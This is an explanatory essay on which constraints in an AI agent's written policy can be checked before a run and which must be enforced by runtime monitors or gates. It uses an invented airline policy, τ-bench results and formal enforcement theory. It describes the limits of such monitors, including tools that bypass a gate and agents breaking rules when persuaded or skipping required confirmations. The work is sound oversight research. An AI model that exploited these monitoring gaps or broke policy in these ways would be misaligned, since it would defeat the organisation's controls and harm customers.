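# Declarative rules and procedural workflows in AI agent policies: what can be checked before a run and what must be enforced during it

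## Business rules, workflows and AI agents

A business rule is a statement of what must or must not hold in an organisation, such as "a refund may not exceed the price of the ticket". Business logic is the part of a program that does the organisation's work, such as looking up the ticket, computing the refund and sending the money. A workflow, also called a procedure, is business logic set out as ordered steps, with branches for different cases. Software engineers have argued since at least the 1990s for keeping rules and workflows separate, largely so that a company can change a rule without searching its programs for it.

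Organisations now include both business rules and workflows in the instructions they write for AI agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing tool calls and reading their results. A tool call is the agent's request to run an outside function with named arguments, for example to move a particular booking to a Tuesday flight. The organisation also gives the agent a written policy, which contains the rules and procedures it should follow. Can an organisation use the old distinction between rules and workflows to determine which constraints on its agent it can check before a run and which it must enforce during the run?

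An agent with a tool for changing bookings can use it to break the booking rules. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents with an airline policy that forbids changes to basic economy flights and warns of its rules that "The API does not check these for the agent" (the API is the programming interface behind the tools). If the model misreads the policy, or a persistent customer persuades it to break a rule, the tool will still change the booking. A check before the run happens once, and engineers can take their time over it. A check during the run delays every action it covers, needs the relevant facts at that moment, and sometimes blocks a request that the policy allows. It would be useful to know in advance which constraints need which kind of check.

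Good models don't make the problem go away, because an airline that owes a regulator a guarantee about personal data can't offer a good average instead. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) accepts that a developer who can spend freely gets "a perfectly good agent" just by giving one of the strongest models the written policy and the tools. That may well be true of the typical conversation. But the benchmark tests agents under cost limits, and its expert-built reference passed 82.2% of its simulated conversations. Not every failure was a broken rule, and more money would presumably buy a better score.

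### What makes a statement a rule

The Business Rules Group's *Business Rules Manifesto* (2003) distinguishes rules from procedures. Under principle 2.2, "Rules are not process and not procedure", and processes and procedures should not contain them. In a common example, an office has the rule "Every new visitor must receive a welcome". Going to the front desk, asking the visitor's name, printing a badge and telephoning the host is one of many procedures that would satisfy this rule. The office could stop printing badges, or another office could use a completely different procedure, without changing the rule. Under principle 2.3, rules apply across procedures, so a company should keep one body of rules and enforce it consistently everywhere.

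Principle 4.3 adds that a set of statements is declarative only if it has "no implicit sequencing". Ross, who edited the Manifesto, explains this in *Being Declarative in Expressing Rules* by recalling punch cards. If a program with one statement per card still works after the cards are shuffled, it is declarative. If it fails, part of its meaning depended on the order of the cards. Ross accepts that one statement can depend logically on another without making the rule set procedural. For example, net profit depends on gross income, so a machine has to compute gross income first, but it can work out that order from the term the two statements share.

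Principle 4.5, "A rule and its enforcement are separate concerns," matters most for agents. Under principle 4.6, rule authors should define rules independently of who enforces them, and where, when and how. The Manifesto therefore separates a rule's content from the time it is checked, and gives no support for inferring that time from the form of the statement. Only principle 5.2 covers checking ahead of time, and it calls for rules written so that people can verify them against each other for consistency. This checks only the rule book, so an airline's agent can still break rules that are consistent with one another.

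Ross also proposed an eleventh article, on how rules relate to processes, which the group left out of the Manifesto as too controversial. The proposal, which Ross published in 2011 in *How Business Processes and Business Rules Relate*, treats a process as a black box. Rules may constrain the state the process needs in order to start, the state while it runs and the state it leaves behind, but not its inner workings. Each of these states belongs to a particular run of the process, with a specific customer and order. In one of Ross's examples, a well-formed declarative rule is enforced partway through a process. The rule requires the branch manager's approval for an extra-large order on credit, so if the manager is away, the process stops until the manager returns.

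### Rules that nobody can break

The formal standard in this area is *Semantics Of Business Vocabulary And Business Rules* (SBVR, 2019), published by the Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards body. OMG adopted the first version in January 2008 and the current one, version 1.5, in December 2019. SBVR divides rules into behavioural rules, which express an obligation or a prohibition, and definitional rules, which express what is always or never the case. The standard now explains this in plain words because the formal definition, "a claim of obligation or of necessity", was opaque to practitioners, according to OMG's *Note for Rule* (2015).

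BRCommunity's *SBVR Speaks*, an explanatory series on the standard, explains that people can violate behavioural rules but not definitional ones, which are true by definition. "Each rental always has exactly one requested car group" is definitional, so a record with no requested car group isn't a rental. "An open rental must not have an intoxicated driver" is behavioural, because a driver can break it by drinking. Only behavioural rules therefore have an enforcement level, which is how severely the organisation acts to enforce the rule.

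An early edition of OMG's *Semantics of Business Vocabulary and Business Rules* shows how much those levels can vary. It works through the rules of a fictional car-hire firm, EU-Rent, and uses the older names "structural" for definitional and "operative" for behavioural. EU-Rent has six levels, which run from strict enforcement down to a guideline that it suggests and never enforces. In between, some of the levels differ mainly in timing:

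| EU-Rent's behavioural rule | Enforcement level | What the level means |
|---|---|---|
| A late return incurs a charge | Strict | The consequence always follows a violation |
| A car in need of service has a scheduled service | Deferred | Enforcement may wait, for example for skilled staff |
| No rental lasts more than 90 days | Pre-authorised | Someone with authority may allow an exception beforehand |
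| A car has a full tank at pick-up | Post-justified | A violation has consequences unless someone approves it afterwards |

All four are obligations, and EU-Rent could write any of them in the form "It is obligatory that…", so the grammar doesn't show which level applies.

The EU-Rent text also contains a note that is relevant to agents. One rule says that when a customer returns a car, the local area of the return branch must own it. According to the note, this would ideally be a structural rule, but EU-Rent "cannot always control car movements as it would like to". If the firm controlled the facts completely, it could make the violation impossible by definition. Because it doesn't, it has to write an obligation and decide what to do about breaches.

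An organisation that builds tools for an agent faces much the same choice, but has far more control over the facts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, makes both choices in a single airline: the booking function enforces one rule and leaves another to the agent. If the agent tries to pay with a method that isn't in the customer's profile, the function returns an error and makes no booking. The free baggage allowance depends on membership level and cabin class, but the agent enters the number of bags to charge for, and the function accepts that number even if it's wrong. Strictly speaking, the payment rule is still behavioural, because the error enforces the rule and isn't part of what a payment is. To the agent, though, it looks like a definitional rule, because any attempt to break it fails.

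### Traces, checks and two meanings of "policy"

A trace is the sequence of actions and results in one run of an agent. In one sample trace from τ²-bench, a customer's phone shows "No Service". The agent looks up the account by phone number and asks the customer to check the phone's status. Airplane mode is on, so the customer turns it off, but there is still no signal. The SIM card is unreadable, so the customer reseats it, and service comes back. Another run of the same task could take a different path to the same end, or go wrong halfway, so nobody has the trace until the run produces it.

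A static check is done before the run, on something that already exists, such as the rule set, the list of tools or a workflow diagram. Runtime enforcement means checking the agent's actions while it runs and, where necessary, stopping or changing them. Reading the airline's rules for contradictions is a static check. Refusing a particular booking change because the ticket is basic economy is runtime enforcement, even if an engineer wrote the code months earlier.

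The word "policy" needs some care, because it names two things that sit very close together in an agent. The written policy is the organisation's document. In τ²-bench it goes into the model's prompt as plain text, under an instruction to follow it. The learned policy is the mapping from what the model has seen to what it does next, held in its trained weights; this is the sense in which researchers in machine learning use the word. The written policy influences the agent only by way of the learned one, and the learned one may contain things the document never mentioned. Shi and colleagues ran into this when they reused the public airline and retail tests. Because a model could recall fees and limits from its training data instead of finding them in the records it was given, they replaced every policy value in both domains. (SBVR has a third meaning, "business policy", for guidance too loose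 for anyone to tell directly whether a given situation complies with it.)

### τ²-bench and pass^k

Several later sections use results from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a customer played by another language model. The agent has tools that read and change a database, and it must follow a written policy. The three settings are an airline with 50 tasks, a retailer with 115 and a telecom company with 114. In the telecom setting, the customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. Depending on the task, the score is based on the final state of the database, what the agent told the customer, or whether particular actions took place.

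Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the reliability measure used with these tests. It is the chance that all of k separate attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. For an agent that succeeds in six attempts out of eight, pass^1 is 0.75 and pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it can be high even for an agent that often fails. Pass^k is more relevant to an airline that handles the same kind of request thousands of times.

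Scores date quickly. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks at the first attempt, while its pass^8 was around 25%. By 2026, according to Sierra, the company behind the benchmarks, frontier models routinely passed 80% of airline, retail and telecom tasks at the first attempt. But the gap between passing once and passing repeatedly persisted on harder tasks. On a new banking domain in early March 2026, GPT-5.2 had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. Old airline scores need particular caution because Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 original tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrects some tasks in all three settings.

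The original test compared the final database with the right answer and checked the agent's messages for the required information. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, and still earn full marks. The database ends up the same either way. A high pass^k on such a test shows that the agent reliably reaches the right result, but not that it followed every rule.

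τ²-bench also offers a rare comparison of one policy in two forms. Barres and colleagues wrote a second version of the telecom support manual that spelled out the workflow for each type of problem. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both did slightly better with it in ordinary use. When the models already had the correct sequence of actions in front of them, the workflow version made them worse, perhaps because it confused them. So the form of a policy can change how well a model follows it, which is a separate matter from whether anyone can check it.

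### An airline with seven rules and one procedure

Real policies are long, so the rest of the discussion uses a small invented one. An airline gives an agent tools to look up customers and bookings, change or cancel bookings, issue refunds and send messages. Its written policy has seven rules and one procedure:

- R1. The agent may not modify a basic economy booking.
- R2. The agent must have identified the customer before any account change.
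- R3. Each change needs the customer's explicit confirmation.
- R4. Refunds to one customer may total at most $500 a day.
- R5. No personal data may go to an unapproved address.
- R6. A receipt must eventually follow every cancellation.
- R7. Offers may not depend on the customer's medical notes.
- P1. For a delay complaint, confirm the delay, compute the compensation, offer it, and record the answer.

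R1, R3 and P1 closely resemble parts of the τ²-bench airline policy, and R2 resembles a rule in the retail policy, where the agent must authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The invented versions are simpler. The original of R1, for example, forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but lets the customer change cabin. The original of P1 mixes rules and a sequence of steps within a few lines. Its rules limit compensation to silver and gold members, people with travel insurance and people flying business, and set the amount at $50 per passenger. Another rule is that the agent should not raise the subject unless the customer asks. The steps require the agent to confirm the facts and change or cancel the reservation before offering compensation. Someone has to separate these pieces before deciding when to check each one.

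Ross's card test separates rules from procedures fairly well in the invented policy. Shuffling R1 to R7 doesn't change what conduct is allowed, but if the steps of P1 are shuffled, the agent may record the answer to an offer it hasn't made.

R2 and R6 fit the definition of a rule less easily. Ross gives "Before the grenade is thrown, remove the safety pin" as an example of an instruction, and R2 also contains a "before". But R2 states what must already be true when an account changes, rather than telling the agent to identify anybody, and an agent that changes no accounts can ignore it. R6 does require something to happen, and Ross holds that a true rule never calls for an action. SBVR's own examples are less strict, since EU-Rent's late-return charge also obliges somebody to do something, so R6 counts as a rule here. R6 also differs from the other rules because it is a liveness property,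 a requirement that something eventually happens. No moment in the run therefore shows that the agent has broken it.

Whether a constraint is a rule or a workflow is a separate question from when to check it, so checking rules statically and enforcing workflows at runtime works only as far as a constraint's form predicts the time of its check. The seven rules have no order among them and are finished before the first customer calls, and principle 5.2 of the Manifesto expects people to compare them with one another at leisure. But R4 requires the airline to add up a customer's refunds for the day, which it can't do before the day has happened. P1 describes events that unfold in time, so it seems natural to monitor them at runtime. But P1 is also written before the first call, so an engineer can check in advance whether any path through it offers compensation before confirming the delay.

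## What can be decided before a run and what only during it

R4 limits the airline's agent to $500 in refunds per customer per day. Suppose the agent refunds a customer $200 in the morning and $250 at noon, then proposes another $100 in the afternoon. The first two refunds comply because they total $450. The airline has to block the third because it would bring the total to $550, even though it is the smallest of the three and would have been allowed if the earlier refunds had totaled $400 or less.

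The usual tool for this is a monitor, which watches one run and can intervene in it. A gate is a monitor that allows or blocks each tool call before it takes effect. The gate for R4 keeps a running total of refunds for each customer and day, and compares that total plus the proposed refund with $500. After it blocks the $100 refund, the total stays at $450, so a $50 refund would still go through.

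### Bad prefixes

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor could enforce by observing a program's steps and stopping the program when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different inputs, so it can enforce only rules with three features. Whether a run complies must depend on that run alone. The monitor must never have to allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the program might stop before the repair. And every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps.

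Rules with these features are safety properties. Every run that violates a safety property starts with a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant. For R4, the refunds of $200, $250 and $100 form a bad prefix, because nothing the agent does later can lower that day's refund total. The gate has to block the step that would complete the bad prefix.

Schneider describes such a monitor as a security automaton, a machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them. One example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". In the "file read" state it has no move for sending a message, so an attempt to send one stops the program. R2 works similarly, with the states "customer not identified" and "customer identified". R4 needs a state for every possible total. Schneider also shows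 that several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules at once if each of them can stop the program. The airline can therefore build separate gates for R1, R2 and R4.

An automaton can miss violations if its description of the program's actions is incomplete. To enforce the rule about files and messages, engineers must find every way the program can send a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the system. If the airline's agent can also issue vouchers that customers exchange for cash, a gate that counts only calls to the refund tool will let customers collect more than $500.

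A monitor can also easily enforce a rule by enforcing a much stronger one. For example, a gate that blocks every refund will never break R4. To rule out such solutions, in later work a monitor must be both sound, meaning that it lets no violation through, and transparent, meaning that it does not interfere with compliant runs. For most of the hard cases below, a monitor can be sound or transparent but not both.

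Builders of agent systems still work within Schneider's limit. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a runtime monitor for agent skills that records the events of a run and turns each decision into a query for a logic solver. Its constraints, such as requiring a particular check before an action or forbidding certain data flows, are all written as safety properties.

### Checking the program beforehand

A program needs no monitor if someone can prove before the run that it never breaks the rule. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider require a static check to decide in finite time, and always correctly, whether any given program obeys the rule. The rules that such a check can enforce are exactly the properties of programs that computer scientists call decidable.

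Whether a program stops within 100 steps is decidable. The program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so a checker can run it for 100 steps on every input up to that length. Whether a program eventually stops is Turing's halting problem, which is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

Many rules about forbidden actions are as hard to check before a run as the halting problem is to solve. In one of Hamlen and colleagues' examples, a program must never write to the first 512 cells of its storage, which stand for the boot sector of a disk. No algorithm can tell in advance, for every program, whether it will ever do so, but a monitor can intervene when the program is about to write to one of those cells. Likewise, for R1, no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever request a change to a basic economy booking, but a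 gate can look up the fare when the request arrives.

In this model, monitors can enforce more rules than static checks can. Hamlen and colleagues place the properties that monitors can enforce within the co-recursively enumerable properties. For each of these, some procedure will expose any program that violates the property in finite time, but may run forever on a program that complies. Monitors can't enforce every property in this class. For example, "no program may ever stop" belongs to it, but a monitor that can only respond to a violation by stopping the program can't enforce that rule. Similarly, a gate that can only block calls can't make an agent act.

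Static checks can still enforce undecidable rules by being conservative. A checker could enforce "eventually stops" by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps, but it would then reject a harmless program that needs 101. Similarly, the airline could enforce R1 by deploying only agents that have no tool for changing bookings. Such an agent would never change a basic economy ticket, but it also couldn't help a business class passenger who wanted to fly a day later.

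The undecidability results concern arbitrary programs with unlimited time, whereas an airline has one particular agent, built on a language model, and can limit the number of turns in a conversation. The airline's case is more like the 100-step case, so an exhaustive check isn't impossible in principle. It is infeasible in practice because even one 20-word customer message, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has 10^80 possible versions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts and information, calls static verification of a whole system containing a large language model "currently impractical" and recommends runtime verification as a complement. The later discussion of policies held in a trained model covers what engineers can learn by examining the model itself.

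### What each check has to work with

The monitors that Hamlen and colleagues describe have the full text of the program, so they can run any static check themselves as soon as the program loads. A static check therefore can't enforce any rule that a monitor can't. Hamlen and colleagues add a caveat that is important for agents. If the static check works from source code but the monitor has only compiled code that has lost some of the information, each may be able to enforce rules that the other can't.

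This difference in information is normal for agents. The gate in front of the airline's tools receives each proposed call with its arguments and can query the booking database. It usually has no access to the model's weights, and it may not receive the conversation either. An engineer who reads the tool definitions beforehand knows every field that each tool can return, but doesn't know who will call or what they will want. So the result that monitors can handle more rules than checks before a run doesn't carry over directly to agents, and the engineer is better placed than the gate to check R7.

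Unlike a check before the run, a monitor may also find a violation only after the program has done part of the job. Suppose the agent moves a customer to another flight by cancelling the old booking and then making a new one. If a gate allows the cancellation but blocks the new booking, it may enforce every rule in the policy and still leave the customer without a seat.

The two kinds of check can also support each other, because a gate is a program, usually far simpler than the model behind it, and can be checked before the run. *Tether* (2026) does this for its benchmark policy, which has 24 rules plus lists of permitted items and exemptions, enough to make mistakes easy. A language model writes proofs that the policy guarantees seven safety conditions, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies them. The proofs use induction on the trace, so they cover every finite sequence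 of actions that the rules allow. A corresponding theorem for the airline would be that no sequence of permitted calls can take a customer's refunds above $500 in a day.

This kind of proof shows that the gate's rules are strong enough whatever the model does, provided that the gate is running and receives every call. It does not predict what the model is likely to do. The proof also addresses a weakness in current runtime monitors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that they guarantee only the next step or a short stretch ahead. According to the survey, model checking, which explores a system's possible states, can handle longer patterns, but realistic tasks have far too many states to explore.

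### Holding an action back

Schneider's monitors can only stop a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied a more powerful kind, which they call edit automata. When the program attempts an action, an edit automaton can hold the action back while letting the program continue as though the action had succeeded. If the held actions later form a compliant sequence, it releases them all. Databases handle transactions similarly, making a group of changes visible only once the whole group is complete.

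This lets a monitor enforce some rules that aren't safety properties. One example is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually carry out an audit. No finite beginning of a run is enough to break this rule, since the audit could always come next. An edit automaton holds back everything the program does until the audit arrives, then releases it all. If the audit never arrives, the program has done nothing observable from outside, so it hasn't broken the rule.

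Ligatti and colleagues show that this works for what they call infinite renewal properties. Under such a property, an endless run complies exactly when it keeps returning to a compliant state, so the automaton keeps getting opportunities to release what it holds. Some ordinary rules don't qualify, such as the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens another resource before it closes the last one, there may never be a moment when everything is closed, even though it eventually closes each resource. R6 has the same problem if one gate serves all the airline's customers, because a new cancellation can always come in before the previous receipt goes out.

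With a separate gate for each conversation, an edit automaton for R6 looks more promising. It would hold back the cancellation until the agent produced the receipt, then release both. But the agent probably needs the result of the cancellation, such as a reference number or the refund amount, to write the receipt. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with an example about email. A monitor can't hold back an email until the program has acted on the reply, because there is no reply until the email is sent.

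Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, turns this difficulty into a theorem about agents. Ray's gate decides on each proposed action before it takes effect, using the actions that have already gone through. Once it allows an action, it can't take it back. If the gate must be both sound and transparent, then it can enforce a policy exactly when two conditions hold: the policy is a safety property, and the gate can recognise which beginnings of a run are still good. (Ray leaves aside the policy that no run at all could satisfy.)

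The main step of the proof starts with a policy that isn't a safety property. Some endless run then violates the policy, although every finite beginning of that run could still be continued into a compliant one. Suppose the gate receives this run one action at a time. At each step, the actions so far, including the new one, are also the beginning of a compliant run, so a transparent gate has to allow the new action. It therefore allows every action in a run that violates the policy.

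Ray's example is the policy that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate cannot determine whether a confirmation will come. Blocking the payment interferes with a run that might have been compliant, but if the gate allows it and no confirmation comes, the money is already gone. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, which is impossible when the action is irreversible. Ray also shows that allowing the gate to replace one action with another enforces no additional policies.

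An engineer can recover some of the edit automaton's power by redesigning the tools. For example, the airline could replace its single payment tool with one that prepares a payment and another that carries it out. A prepared payment has no effect outside the airline, so the airline can hold or discard it. This only works when the agent can continue without the real result, so it doesn't work for a conversation, where the agent needs the customer's replies. Still, whether an action is irreversible often depends on how an engineer designed the tool.

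The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to the questions its rules raise. For R1, that means reading a fare from a database. For R5, someone or something has to decide whether a message contains personal data. Judges can make mistakes when a rule's terms need judgment, and Ray deals with that problem separately.

### A deadline for the receipt

R6, the receipt rule, is a liveness property, so it has no bad prefix. Requiring a receipt within 24 hours of every cancellation turns it into a safety property, because a cancellation followed by 24 hours without a receipt is a bad prefix. Schneider describes the same change for rules about access to a shared resource, where replacing "nobody waits forever" with "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum" produces a safety property.

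Unfortunately, a gate still can't enforce the new version. Time runs out whether or not the agent does anything, and no monitor can stop the clock. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), make this precise by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules with time limits:

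- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three units of time. A monitor can enforce this by blocking logins until enough time has passed.
- A delivery must follow every request within three units of time. A monitor can't enforce this by stopping the system, because the tick that completes the violation is not something it can block.

R6 with a 24-hour deadline is like the rule about deliveries. When the deadline passes, the monitor can report the failure but has no tool call to block. Ray's theorem needs care when time is involved, partly because its model assumes that the gate can block any action in the policy. A gate can't block a clock tick, so a policy that includes clock ticks doesn't fit the model directly.

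Schneider points out that the difficulty goes away if the limit counts steps of the program instead of seconds. The airline could require the receipt to be one of the next three tool calls after a cancellation. A gate can enforce this by allowing two other calls and then blocking everything except the receipt. The agent can't break the rule, but it can stop making calls, and then the customer gets no receipt. Schneider's example has the same gap. Once a customer has paid, the automaton blocks every action by the seller except providing the service, but a seller who does nothing still complies.

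Another option is to require the agent to send the receipt before a step it has to take anyway. One of the constraints *VIGIL* lists requires the agent to meet an obligation before it releases a piece of work. The airline could similarly block the call that closes a conversation until the agent has sent the receipt. This would catch an agent that forgets, but it would not help if the customer hangs up or the connection fails first.

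The problem seems to come partly from considering endless runs. Real conversations end, and anyone can then tell whether the receipt went out. A scheduled job could send any that are missing, but it would repair the damage without preventing the bad call. The simplest solution is probably to have the cancellation function send the receipt itself. An engineer can then test that function before the first customer calls, just as they can test the function in τ-bench that refuses a payment method missing from the customer's profile. R6 would no longer depend on the agent's memory, although the mail server could still fail.

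### Whether a rule can ever block anything

The static checks so far have been about programs. A rule set also exists before the run, but questions about the rules alone are not always easy to settle in advance. Ray shows that this depends on what the rules can express.

A rule set that can never block anything probably contains a mistake, such as a condition that can never be true. Ray proves that it is undecidable whether a rule set could ever block anything if the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so one can write a rule set that imitates a chosen program step by step and blocks an action only if that program halts. A checker that could always tell whether such a rule set ever blocks anything would solve the halting problem.

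An airline might well want counters that go up and down, such as a customer's balances of loyalty points and travel vouchers. No checker can guarantee a correct answer for every rule set that a language with such counters allows. This doesn't mean a checker will fail on a sensible rule about points and vouchers, since airlines don't write their rules to imitate a computer.

A gate can easily enforce these same rules during a run. It updates the counters after each action and blocks the next action if the rules forbid it, without ever having to work out whether that could happen. Yet no general method can answer a simple question about the rules before the run, even with no agent involved.

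Ray also describes a restricted language in which the question is decidable. Its counters can only go up, a rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter, and each customer's counter must be independent of every other customer's. The problem is then in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, though solving it may still take a long time.

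R4 shows why these restrictions help. Its total can only rise, so it stays above $500 once it passes that limit, and the checker can treat all higher totals as the same. In whole dollars, the checker replaces a total n by min(n, 501), which leaves 502 cases (the totals from 0 to 500, and "more than 500"). Because one customer's refunds don't affect another's limit, the checker can consider a single imaginary customer instead of a million real ones. Each day gets a new counter, so no counter has to go back to zero, but the airline needs a clock it can trust to date each refund correctly.

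The restricted language also covers rules like R2, where the agent must identify a customer before it touches the account, and rules that forbid sending anything after a user has withdrawn permission. But it is easy to write a rule that falls outside the language by accident. "Refunds to a customer may not exceed what that customer has paid" sounds as simple as R4, but it compares two running totals. Ray notes that comparisons between counters can make checking as hard as it is without the restrictions, even if the counters only go up.

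Basin and colleagues found a similar boundary when they asked whether a monitor can enforce a given policy at all. This is decidable, again in PSPACE, for policies that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, but undecidable for policies written as context-free grammars, which can describe patterns nested to any depth.

### Rules that compare runs

R7 forbids offers that depend on a customer's medical notes. Suppose two customers have the same membership level and the same delay on the same flight, but only one has a note about a heart condition. The agent offers one of them a $50 voucher and the other a $100 voucher. Either offer might be acceptable on its own, so if the agent broke R7, the evidence appears only when the two conversations are compared.

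Researchers in computer security call this kind of requirement noninterference. In its original form, it requires that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. Showing a violation therefore takes two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs. Schneider had already observed that monitors cannot enforce such rules, because whether information flows from one place to another in a run depends partly on what would have happened in other runs.

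Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply the idea to agents. They allow for the fact that an agent may legitimately use part of the sensitive information. Their example is an assistant that may tell other people when its user is free but not why the user is busy. For any two runs t and t′, their condition is:

If low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

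Here low(t) is the ordinary input, such as the request for a meeting, and hi(t) is the sensitive context, in this case the calendar. D picks out the part of the calendar the assistant may use, which is whether each slot is free. The assistant's outward message is obs(t), and α keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as which slots are offered. The assistant violates the condition if it offers ten o'clock when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting but eleven o'clock when the same slot is a confidential job interview, even though the user is free at both times.

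Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violations of this kind. For any run, there could be an agent that can produce only that run. This agent satisfies the condition because there is no other run to compare it with, so an alarm on that run would be a false alarm. Since this is true of every run, such a monitor can never raise an alarm at all. Improving the monitor, or using a stronger model to do the monitoring, doesn't change this.

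The theorem uses a strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose the agent wrote in its working notes that it was lowering an offer because of the customer's heart condition. Most airlines would want an alarm in that case, but it would be false under this definition. Monitoring can therefore still be useful for R7, but it can't catch every violation without raising false alarms. A monitor could block every offer once the agent has opened the medical notes. This rule is a safety property, much like Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file, and it would prevent every violation that comes from reading the notes. It would also block every innocent offer made after the notes were opened. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often the agent has a good reason to open them.

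The airline could instead compare runs by giving the agent the same request with and without a medical note. Because a language model's output can vary randomly, an agent may make two different offers to the same customer by chance, so one difference proves little. Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of samples can establish with certainty, for every possible agent, whether the note affects the offer. Enough samples can still give good statistical evidence, which may be all an airline needs for an audit, but they don't stop the agent from making a particular offer to a particular customer.

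Hamlen and colleagues suggest a different approach, using the example of a directory that contains a file whose existence must stay secret. Programs can ask for a list of the directory's contents, and a program complies if it behaves exactly as it would if the file weren't there. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare what the program does with what it would have done without the file. But an engineer can change the program before it runs so that any list it receives leaves out the secret file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and any other program can no longer react to it. The engineer therefore doesn't need to determine whether the original program complied.

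For the airline, this means removing the medical notes from what the customer look-up returns. Pandey and colleagues likewise propose that agents generate each message using only the information they are permitted to use for that purpose. They point out that this can require an extra run of the model, and that the agent can't use the remaining information even where it would help. An agent that arranges wheelchairs presumably needs some medical information, so the airline might give that job to one agent and the offers to another that never receives the notes.

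An engineer can check this before the first call by going through the fields that the look-up returns. This needs some care, because information from the notes may also appear elsewhere. If a member of staff once read the notes and added a special-assistance code to the booking, an agent that reads the code can still make offers that depend on the notes. But the check is finite, and it covers every conversation the agent will have, as long as nobody adds another way for the agent to get the same information.

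### The eight constraints

The table below lists the airline's seven rules and one procedure. "Safety, given a judgment" means that the constraint is a safety property once someone has decided what its terms cover, such as which words count as a confirmation.

| Constraint | Form | Kind of requirement | How the airline can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1. No changes to basic economy | Rule | Safety | A gate looks up the fare at each call |
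| R2. Identify the customer before account changes | Rule | Safety | A gate records whether identification has happened |
| R3. Explicit confirmation of each change | Rule | Safety, given a judgment | A gate, if something can judge the customer's words |
| R4. At most $500 in refunds a day | Rule | Safety | A gate keeps a total for each customer and day |
| R5. No personal data to unapproved addresses | Rule | Safety, given a judgment | A gate, if something can judge the content |
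| R6. A receipt eventually follows a cancellation | Rule | Liveness | No gate can; the cancellation function can send the receipt |
| R7. Offers don't depend on medical notes | Rule | Comparison of runs | No gate can without false alarms; the airline can withhold the notes |
| P1. Confirm, compute, offer, record | Workflow | Safety for the order, liveness for completion | A gate for the order; a check of the written paths beforehand |

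P1 has two entries because a requirement on single runs can combine a safety property with a liveness property. Offering compensation before confirming the delay is a bad prefix, and a gate can block it if the offer goes through a tool. Recording the customer's answer has to happen eventually, so P1 also has the same difficulties as R6.

The table gives little support for the proposed mapping, in which the airline would check its rules before the run and enforce its workflow during it. Five of the seven rules need a gate while the agent is running. R7 is best handled before the run, but by inspecting a tool, since reading the rule book would not help. P1, the only workflow, is also the only constraint whose text lays out paths that an engineer can examine in advance. The seven constraints labelled "rule" in the second column are of three quite different kinds.

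Two other questions predict much better when a constraint is checked. The first is whether a violation always shows up within a finite initial part of a single run. The second is whether the gate can block the action that completes the violation. For example, it can block a refund but can't stop a deadline from passing. If both answers are yes and the gate has the facts it needs, the airline can enforce the constraint during the run. Otherwise, the airline has to change the tools or information the agent receives, or accept false alarms or repairs after the event.

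## Checking the rule set before the agent runs

The airline can check its rules against each other and against the agent's tools before the agent serves any customers. An engineer might find that two rules conflict or that a rule can never apply. Like the proofs about a gate, these findings establish limits on what the agent can do if every tool call passes through the gate, but they don't predict what it will try.

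### The tool list

The list of tools is the easiest thing to check. An agent with no refund tool can't refund anyone, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the list. The result holds for every conversation until someone adds a tool.

The list is less informative when a tool is very general. For example, the agents that *Tether* monitors run shell commands. The shell is only one tool, but a single command can start a Python script that reads files and sends them over the network.

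Narrower tools seem to reduce violations even without a gate. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) cites an experiment by Hong and colleagues on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with electronic medical records. Under a set of 23 rules, 39% of runs were unsafe when the agent could send raw web requests to the records system, compared with 23% when each kind of request had its own tool with fixed fields. The reduction is useful, but a 23% rate is still far too high for a hospital.

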